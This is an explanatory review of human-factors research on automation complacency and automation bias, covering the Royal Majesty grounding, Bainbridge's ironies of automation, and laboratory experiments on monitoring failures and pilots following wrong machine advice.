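# Automation Complacency and Brittle Decision Aids: Classic Findings and What They Mean for AI Assistance

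## Why people are asked to back up automation

Automation complacency occurs when people supervising an automated system tend to check it less than the situation warrants, so they miss its failures or notice them late. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, first in aviation and process control and later in medicine. They also described a related problem, automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Both can arise wherever a machine is usually right and a person is responsible for catching its errors. That arrangement began in cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges, and it now extends to software that reads medical images, drafts text or carries out tasks as an agent.

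### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, in clear weather and calm seas, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, and its officers believed it was 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

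In its 1997 report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind steadily pushed the ship off its track.

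The receiver warned the crew only by chirping for one second and then showing "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on a display in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. A different company, STN Atlas, had made the autopilot. Its designers expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, and they had not programmed the autopilot to read the code this receiver used to mark its data as invalid. So the autopilot kept steering by the estimates as though they were satellite fixes.

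The autopilot did have a loud alarm for bad position data. It sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was on dead reckoning too, both devices were using the same compass and speed log. Their positions agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted, so the alarm stayed silent. The officers had some reason to trust that silence, because in earlier, brief GPS interruptions the alarm had usually sounded and the map on the radar screen had jumped about. The equipment had otherwise worked well for three and a half years.

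The officers could have checked the GPS against a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on shore and showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship was by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers did plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal a GPS error.

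In the last hours there were stronger signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target about where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west, but glare hid it and the screen showed the ship on track, so he did not check further. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual three metres, it might have warned him 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

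According to the NTSB, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. The agency named the officers' overreliance on the automation as a probable cause, along with the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Overreliance here means relying on an aid when it is wrong and the person could have known better. The term applies because the officers could have caught the error using the Loran-C receiver and the lookouts' reports.

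### From doing a task to supervising it

On older ships, the watch officer gathered information about the ship's position and used it to control the ship. On the Royal Majesty, the officer watched equipment that did both, and was, in the NTSB's phrase, "out of the control loop". The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that if all went well "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and proposed that in the next stage of development the machine should do the supervising too.

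How much the job changes depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. The depth sounder on the Royal Majesty was an alarm. It could alert the officer to shallow water, but the officer then had to work out why the water was shallow and what to do. A control-room computer that names the likely cause of a fault and suggests which valve to close makes a recommendation, which the operator may accept or reject. The ship's autopilot, in the mode the crew had selected, had full automatic control of the steering. It compared the ship's position with the planned track, chose a correction and moved the rudder without needing the crew's approval. Alarms and recommendations are decision aids because they leave the final decision to a person, whereas a person overseeing an autopilot can only step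 in.

David Kaber and Mica Endsley devised a finer scale, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*. The scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defines ten levels by whether the person, the computer or both perform each part. At the "decision support" level, the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer carries it out.

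### Bainbridge's argument

Twelve years before the grounding, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why jobs like the watch officer's turn out so badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly covers process industries, where operators oversee a plant from a control room, with some examples from flight decks.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a designer who sees operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the operator is still left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them. In most plants, they consist of checking that the automatic system works and, when it does not, taking over or calling someone who can.

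Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a beginner again. How much skill people lose in practice is a question for later studies. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The job then requires more skill and a lighter workload than average, at a time when the operator has neither.

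Taking over from automation also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished two kinds. The first is general knowledge of how a plant behaves, which operators learn by acting on it and seeing what happens, and recall best when they use it often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this knowledge, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm must act without it.

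Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A traditional answer is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty support her observation.

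Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", and her last argument for this applies even to a monitor who pays full attention. A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

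Bainbridge's argument goes too far for some systems, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it if the checker has evidence that does not depend on the machine. The Royal Majesty's officers could not have recalculated a satellite fix, but they could have read the Loran-C receiver or looked for a buoy. The argument is strongest where no such evidence exists, or where consulting it takes as long as doing the work by hand.

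Bainbridge gave two reasons for keeping a person in an automated system: automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Her recommendations assume that a person stays. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is out of control.

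No one can simulate an unknown fault, so training should give operators general strategies more than drilled responses. In "Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. The Royal Majesty's owner had spent little on training. The ship's second officer had three weeks of instruction on the job, probably with very little experience of malfunctions, and the company had bought none of the available simulator courses.

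Bainbridge was also wary of computers that only give advice. She argued that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in being "intelligent".

The paper relies mostly on reasoning and has few measurements, but its argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the premise she attributed to designers, arguing that her own discipline also tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation seldom work unless people adapt them to the situation. If that is right, a design that leaves the operator only to watch loses adaptation that the system needs in routine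 operation as well as in emergencies.

### Names for what goes wrong

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced four terms that researchers still use. "Use" is operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can show up as monitoring failures or biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation, including rejecting its good advice. "Abuse" is designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Bainbridge had made the same complaint, and Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

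Disuse gets less attention than misuse because it seldom causes accidents, but it still does harm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite paper mills where some operators undermined the benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

False alarms are a common reason operators ignore automated warnings. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of normal checks, and that one check in 10,000 involves a fault. In 10,000 checks, the alarm will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the real fault too. Parasuraman and Riley criticized designers for setting alarm thresholds without considering how rare the condition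 is.

Misuse produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. The Royal Majesty's officers made this error when they assumed the ship's position was correct because no alarm had sounded. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice. The chief officer came close to this when he accepted a radar target as the expected buoy because the electronic map placed the buoy there.

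An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right under a given set of conditions. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable with its antenna connected, but that record didn't show how accurate it would be with the antenna cable disconnected. A system is brittle if it tends to work well in the situations its designers anticipated and fail sharply in others.

### Where the word "complacency" came from

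The term "automation complacency" comes from aviation. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines jet crashed into the Florida Everglades while its crew were busy with a blown indicator bulb. None of them noticed that the autopilot had disconnected, although an alarm sounded (Harris, 2014, *Improving aircraft safety*). In April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let pilots and controllers report hazards in confidence, and it received 1,464 reports in the first three months.

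Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) warned in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that growing automation had brought human-factors problems whose potential for harm "may not be fully understood". In one of their examples, which resembles the later Royal Majesty case, radar processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The indication that should have shown controllers their display was frozen also failed, so they saw an apparently normal picture.

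The reporting system came to define complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...", as quoted by Gawron. This definition combines a state of mind, a lapse in behaviour and a judgement that the person should have known better, and an incident report rarely contains enough evidence to establish all three. According to the entry *Complacency* on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, critics object that the word replaces one large, vague term with another and gives the illusion of having explained the risk.

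The Everglades crew may have trusted the autopilot too much, or they may simply have been distracted by the bulb. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley, whose work Gawron summarises, analysed 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. They found that failure to monitor was the most common problem, and that the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. They counted overreliance on automation as a separate reason.

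In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called for experiments on complacency in place of anecdotes. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to show that people checked a machine less often than its track record justified. A missed failure would not be enough, because someone who checks at a sensible rate will still miss some failures.

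## How attention moves away from a reliable system

For a decade, few researchers ran the experiments Wiener had called for. Then Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and two colleagues had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, helped by an automated system that sometimes failed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Much of the later work on complacency repeats, extends or disputes their experiment.

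### The 1993 experiment

Participants did two tasks by hand while supervising a computer that did a third. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The computer watched four engine gauges for faults, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the year before, details the method of what was almost certainly the first part of the study, with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and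 press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

The computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels of reliability every ten minutes. The researchers expected the steady systems to cause more trouble than the changeable one, at either level of reliability. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and do not revise that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

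The results matched the prediction. People using automation with constant reliability detected 33% of the faults that the computer missed, compared with 82% for people using automation with varying reliability. The two groups had been about equally good at the task by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes of automation. After about 20 minutes the gap was large, and it lasted for the rest of the four half-hour sessions.

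Among people whose computer stayed equally reliable throughout, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 87.5% or 56% of the faults. That is odd if people adjust their checking to a system's track record, because the worse system left them seven faults to find every ten minutes and the better one left two. They may not have known how bad the worse system was. The pointer jumped back to the centre when they caught a fault, but a fault they missed simply went away, so someone who seldom looked would have seen little reason to look more.

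The effect was large enough that people and computer together caught more faults with the less reliable system. When reliability alternated, the computer caught an average of 11.5 faults in 16 and people caught 82% of the other 4.5, for a total of about 95%. When the system stayed at its better level, the computer caught 14 and people caught roughly a third of the other two, for a total of about 92%. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning to imitate a complete breakdown. The people who had worked with constant reliability improved, but still did worse than those who had worked with the alternating system.

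### Why boredom is not enough to explain it

Boredom was probably not the main cause of the missed failures, although Bainbridge had warned that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long. If it were, the people with the least to do should have missed the most. In the second part of the 1993 study, participants had only the gauges to watch, with no joystick or fuel tanks. They caught nearly all of the failures, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant or varied.

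People missed failures only when other work competed for their attention, so the gauges were not simply too dull to watch. The experimenters encouraged this shift of attention by telling participants to focus on the other two tasks because the computer would handle the gauges. But they also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Pilots using an autopilot face much the same conflicting demands.

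Another experiment in the 1992 report shows attention moving in the other direction. The researchers automated one of the three tasks at a time for ten minutes and left the other two to the participants. When the computer ran the joystick or fuel task, people responded faster to faults on the gauges, although the benefit shrank with practice. They monitored the automated task only loosely. Participants later reported noticing half of the small irregularities the researchers had planted in the joystick task when it was automated, 40% of those in the gauge task and a quarter of those in the fuel task.

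However, this account doesn't explain why Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' joystick or fuel scores. If people in the constant-reliability groups had moved their attention from the gauges to these manual tasks, they should have done better at them than the varying-reliability group, which kept watching the gauges. The researchers concluded that the varying-reliability group had not neglected the manual tasks to monitor the gauges better. The scores may have been too coarse to show a small gain, or extra attention to the joystick may not have helped. The experiments therefore show that the effect requires competing tasks, but they don't show that people made good use of the attention they withdrew from the gauges.

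Later work suggests that both too much work and too little can hurt performance. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic with automation that handled 24 of 30 potential collisions and missed six. Every three minutes the students rated their workload from 1 to 10. For each point a student's rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. If idleness were the cause, a higher workload should have made them more likely to resolve it.

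In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot and judge its actions for about 90 minutes, with no other task. The interval between actions ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after long waits, and cameras showed that their eyes explored the display less in the seconds before the autopilot acted. With 12 participants the estimates are rough, but the study indicates that people can disengage without a competing task. The slower responses are a milder problem than the missed faults in the 1993 study.

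### Other explanations and how researchers tested them

Failures in the 1993 experiment came every few minutes, whereas an aircraft system may work for years without one. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by including only one failure in a session. People still missed it more often when they had the other tasks to do, and more often late in the session than early. The decline over time matches older research on vigilance, so fatigue probably adds to the effect of competing tasks.

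*Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested whether people missed the faults because the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the joystick and fuel displays. The study moved the gauges to the centre and repeated the comparison with 12 people who were not pilots. Those using automation of constant reliability again monitored poorly, and those using automation of varying reliability did not. In the same year, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that people were looking at both whenever they steered, and the effect remained. People can evidently look at a gauge without noticing that it has moved, so a designer cannot fix the problem just by putting the automated display where the operator is already looking.

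Eye movements do matter in other settings. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid. Controllers who missed the conflict made fewer fixations on the radar display, where the evidence was. This is better evidence for a shift of attention than the 1993 results, because the researchers measured where people looked as well as what they missed. Together with the results from the superimposed gauges, it suggests that people can miss a failure either because they don't look at the relevant display or because they look at it without taking in what it shows.

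The controllers are also evidence that complacency isn't limited to beginners. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested the effect of practice by giving 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation before the experiment. High, constant reliability still increased complacency. They found that the level of reliability mattered, which the 1993 experiment had not, so it is unsettled how much of the effect comes from reliability being constant and how much from it being high. We can't infer much from either experiment about someone who has used the same system for ten years. A later section covers training that deliberately exposes people to failures, which is different from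 simple practice.

In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical research institute, had people monitor simulated air traffic for two hours, with no other task, using an aid that flagged conflicts. The aid failed twice, once early and once late, and the researchers found no reliable sign that it had made people complacent. The result fits the 1993 study, in which people who only had to monitor also did well, though when it first appeared it seemed to count against the idea of complacency.

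### The first failure

Someone who has never seen a system fail has less reason to watch it. Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" for cases where people miss an automated system's first failure, or respond to it slowly, and then handle later failures better. Slides from a U.S. National Academies workshop compare such a first failure to a "black swan", an event so rare that people do not consider that it could happen to them.

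The idea is plausible, but only some experiments have found a clear difference between the first failure and later ones. One reason for the mixed results is that each participant supplies only one observation of a first failure, so a small study can easily miss a real effect or find a false one. People also have to notice the first failure to learn from it. Participants in the 1993 experiment could have met dozens of failures and still missed two-thirds of them, so inexperience with failure cannot be the whole cause of poor monitoring.

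*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 192 people controlled simulated air traffic with one or both of two aids. One aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the participant to resolve the conflict. The other resolved conflicts itself. Each participant experienced only one failure.

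The baseline group had only the conflict-resolving automation. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher in the group that had only highlighting. Among people who had both aids, it was 15 points above the baseline if both failed. If the highlighting still worked, it was 8 points below the baseline, and people responded 23.6 seconds faster. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlights to decide where to look, and so failed to examine aircraft that weren't highlighted. That agrees with what happened to Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers. The experiment had no second failure, so it does not show whether people would have done better the next time.

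### How often should a person check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that experiments like these do not demonstrate complacency, because the researchers counted missed failures without first working out how often a person with several things to watch should have checked the automated system. For a system that almost never fails, the best rate of checking may be very low. Engineers have built models of how people divide their attention in monitoring tasks. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, these models assume that how fully people process information depends on its expected value and on the effort of getting it.

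A simple example shows how such a rate can be calculated. Suppose a system develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 hours on average, and the fault continues until somebody checks. Let each check cost one unit of effort, and let each hour of an undetected fault do as much harm as 500 checks. A person who checks every T hours spends 1/T units an hour on checking. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours before the person finds it. The expected harm per hour is therefore

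(1/1,000) × 500 × T/2 = T/4

and the total cost per hour is 1/T + T/4. This is lowest when T is 2, so the person should check every two hours.

If the system is 100 times as reliable, with one fault in 100,000 hours, the quantity to minimize becomes 1/T + T/400, and the best interval is 20 hours. A person who follows this schedule perfectly will leave a fault undiscovered for ten hours on average, and sometimes for nearly 20. An investigator who knew only that a fault had gone unnoticed for ten hours might well wrongly conclude that the person was complacent.

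The calculation also shows when the charge of complacency is fair. The officers on the Royal Majesty were already plotting the ship's position every hour. Taking some of those positions from the Loran-C receiver would have required almost no extra effort, and a navigation error could do great harm. Under those conditions, the best interval between checks is short even for a very reliable GPS, and 34 hours is far too long.

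The calculation is different for the 1993 experiment, because a fault disappeared after ten seconds. Looking every ten seconds would catch every fault, and looking every 20 seconds would catch half. Each additional look, up to one every ten seconds, adds the same chance of catching a fault, so it is worth looking either every ten seconds or not at all. The 87.5% system missed two faults in 600 seconds, so each look has a 2 × 10/600, or one in 30, chance of finding one. With the 56% system the chance is about one in nine. If missing a fault is worse than the effort of 30 looks, people should look every ten seconds with either system.

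Bagheri and Jamieson reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model of this kind of flight simulation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they calculated that the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, meaning that their pattern of looking was further from the best one. But these people became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson reasoned that complacency from growing trust in a steady system would have made them less efficient, so it did not explain the poor monitoring.

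Moray and Inagaki were right that a missed failure proves nothing by itself, but it is hard to justify the 1993 participants' misses on those grounds. The group whose system had a constant reliability of 56% had seven faults to find in every ten minutes, while the varying-reliability group had an average of 4.5. Looking at the gauges was therefore more worthwhile for the first group, yet the second group found most of the faults. Looking did not seem to interfere much with the other tasks, since the people who monitored well steered and managed fuel as well as everyone else. It is hard to find a value for catching a fault that would make both groups' behaviour optimal.

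The experimenters did not tell participants how much a missed fault mattered relative to a poorly steered circle, or how often the computer would fail. Participants who took the instruction to focus on the manual tasks literally could have decided that the gauges mattered very little. Later researchers avoided this problem by using aids that recommend a diagnosis, which let them list exactly which readings a person must inspect to verify the advice and count how many the person skips. The next section covers those experiments along with the research on wrong recommendations.

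### Is complacency only a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more sweeping criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), similar to one Dekker had already made with David Woods. They called complacency a "folk model", an everyday word that researchers use as though it named a psychological mechanism. They objected that the explanation is circular. An investigator says a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the warning. Such an explanation fits every accident after the fact, so no observation can count against it. It also discourages people from asking what the crew was doing, what the display showed and why the crew's actions seemed reasonable to them.

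In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended several ideas that the critics had attacked, including trust in automation and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers had defined these ideas in measurable terms, distinguished them from performance itself, and used them to make predictions that could turn out false.

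The experiments give them a good deal of support. Parasuraman's group predicted in advance that constant reliability would produce worse monitoring than varying reliability, which does not follow from the word "complacency" alone. The prediction was testable, and it failed when people had only one task, which told the researchers something about the cause. Eye tracking also lets a researcher record how a person divides their attention before anything has gone wrong, which avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel described.

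But the reply is much stronger for laboratory work than for accident reports. Even the 1993 experiment measured only whether people caught faults, and the researchers inferred complacency from the misses. An accident investigator usually has even less evidence: one crew and one missed failure, with no eye tracking or comparison group. Saying "the crew was complacent" then adds little to "the crew did not notice", so Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint still applies. A statement such as "the officers took every position from one receiver" is more useful because it describes an action that someone can check.

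### Does trust cause poor monitoring?

How much people say they trust automation is only weakly linked to how well they catch its failures, and sometimes those who report more trust catch more failures. Under the usual explanation of complacency, people come to trust a reliable system and so stop checking it, which means those who report the most trust should catch the fewest.

Some researchers have used questionnaires to identify people prone to complacency. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) summarises a study in which 40 undergraduates completed a scale of complacency potential and then did the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment. Those with high scores monitored the automated system worse. They also did worse on the manual joystick task, so the scale may have picked out people who were less attentive in general. Its scores correlated at 0.60 with a scale of proneness to boredom and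 at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention and memory, which means that it shared about half its variation with the latter. The researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent, but given these results, it is doubtful that attitudes to machines are the part of personality that matters.

Researchers can also ask people how much they trust a system while they are using it. In an earlier air traffic experiment by the Griffiths team, people whose trust had risen above their own average were slower to deal with the next failure, by up to ten seconds for each point on the scale, as the usual explanation predicts. Griffiths and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, with the same automation and the same number of people in one condition, and did not find this delay again. The new study also included a condition with less automation. Across the whole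 study, people were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their trust had risen. People who trusted the automation more than others did performed no differently.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation will be right. Someone who has learned what a system can and cannot do may trust it more and also know where to look for its mistakes. That would explain the positive result, but the researchers found it only after failing to find the effect they expected, and they call for more research before anyone relies on it. Their two studies also had conflicting results on fatigue and workload.

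Studies of where people look are no more consistent. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes empirical findings as scarce, although earlier work by the same researchers had suggested that people who trust automation more look at it less. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, found that neither trust nor the way people divided their visual attention changed over time, although both are usually expected to shift as people get used to a system. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* did find a link in a driving simulator study with 34 participants, where drivers who trusted the automation more spent more time looking at displays inside the car.

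Some of the apparent support for a link between trust and how often people look at the automation comes from the way researchers measure trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, many researchers treat eye movements as a measure of trust in their own right, and count people who look at the automation more often as trusting it less. This may be reasonable for some purposes, but a researcher who infers trust from how seldom people look cannot then use trust to explain why they seldom look. Only studies that measure trust separately, for example by asking people, can test whether trust causes them to look less.

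The best evidence that attitudes matter comes from *Understanding Is Key*, an observational study of railway signallers using an automated system in normal operation. Signallers who reported more faith in the system, and a better understanding of it, left it unmonitored for longer and intervened less often. Understanding distinguished them from the other signallers more clearly than belief in the system's reliability or competence did, contrary to what the researchers expected from laboratory studies. The researchers warned that this pattern could lead to complacency where monitoring is critical to safety. It could also mean that experienced signallers knew when the system needed watching. Distinguishing between these explanations would require working out how often the signallers should have checked the system.

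## How people come to follow wrong advice

When a decision aid recommends an action, people may fail to look at the evidence, as in the monitoring experiments, but they may also follow the recommendation against evidence on the screen in front of them. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka grouped both failures under the term automation bias. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, define it as using automation as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, in place of vigilance. For example, a pilot takes this shortcut by shutting down an engine because a warning display reads "engine fire", without looking at any other instrument.

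The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision. Because the aid is usually right, the shortcut usually leads to the right decision. An observer sees no sign of the shortcut until the aid fails and the person makes an omission or commission error.

### The 1999 experiment

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without an aid. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

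The aid failed to report six of the 100 events in the flights and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Anyone who noticed a disagreement therefore knew to believe the gauges and the map over the aid.

The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce (41%), while the unaided group missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). One person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% has no direct comparison because the unaided group received no instructions and so could not make commission errors.

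On average, these students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they answered that question after the flights and may only have been describing what they had done. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports several explanations from Skitka: people prefer the course that takes least thought, they put in less effort when they share a job, and they defer to a computer they believe is cleverer than they are. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

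Despite its failures, the aid improved performance overall. The aided group responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and the unaided group to 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it gained people about 11.2 correct responses. On the 12 where it was wrong, it cost them about 6.2. That is a gain of 0.127 for each event where the aid was right and a loss of 0.515 for each event where it was wrong. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, and people behave the same way whatever *p* is, the aid helps as long as

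0.127 × (1 − *p*) > 0.515 × *p*

which is true when *p* is below about 0.20. So this aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on one event in five. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they seldom are. If each mistake caused by the aid did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in 40.

### Pilots and crews

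The students had only ten minutes of practice, and nothing depended on their mistakes. Pilots made the same kind of error in a more realistic setting. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays similar to a Boeing 747-400's. The researchers reminded them beforehand that they could confirm an engine fire from five other indications. When the warning system falsely indicated a fire, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

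Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. When these pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator therefore can't rely on a pilot's statement that other instruments confirmed a warning, even if the pilot is sincere.

Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, describes a case in which contradictory evidence was available but took some care to read. Twelve US Army helicopter pilots flew a full-motion simulator fitted with an extra warning display, and dealt with 14 failures. In the last one, the first engine was failing, but the display named a fault in the second and instructed the pilot to shut it down. The real fault and the displayed one both lower the first engine's speed reading, so a glance at that dial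 seemed to confirm the display. The torque readings, which show how hard each engine is working, were the opposite of what the displayed fault would produce.

Of the 12 pilots, five ignored the display and followed the correct procedure. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Three began to follow the display, and two of them realised their mistake in time. The third reduced power on the good engine, went no further and landed, saying he "could not resolve the conflict". All 12 had handled a similar fault correctly earlier in the session, and the more experienced pilots did no better than the others.

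The pilots had some reason to trust the display over their instruments. In the failure just before this one, the display had correctly warned them of a danger that the helicopter's own warning system did not show, and following it prevented an accident. The sample is too small to estimate how often pilots would make this mistake, but the result shows that qualified pilots can make it with a display they have used for only one session.

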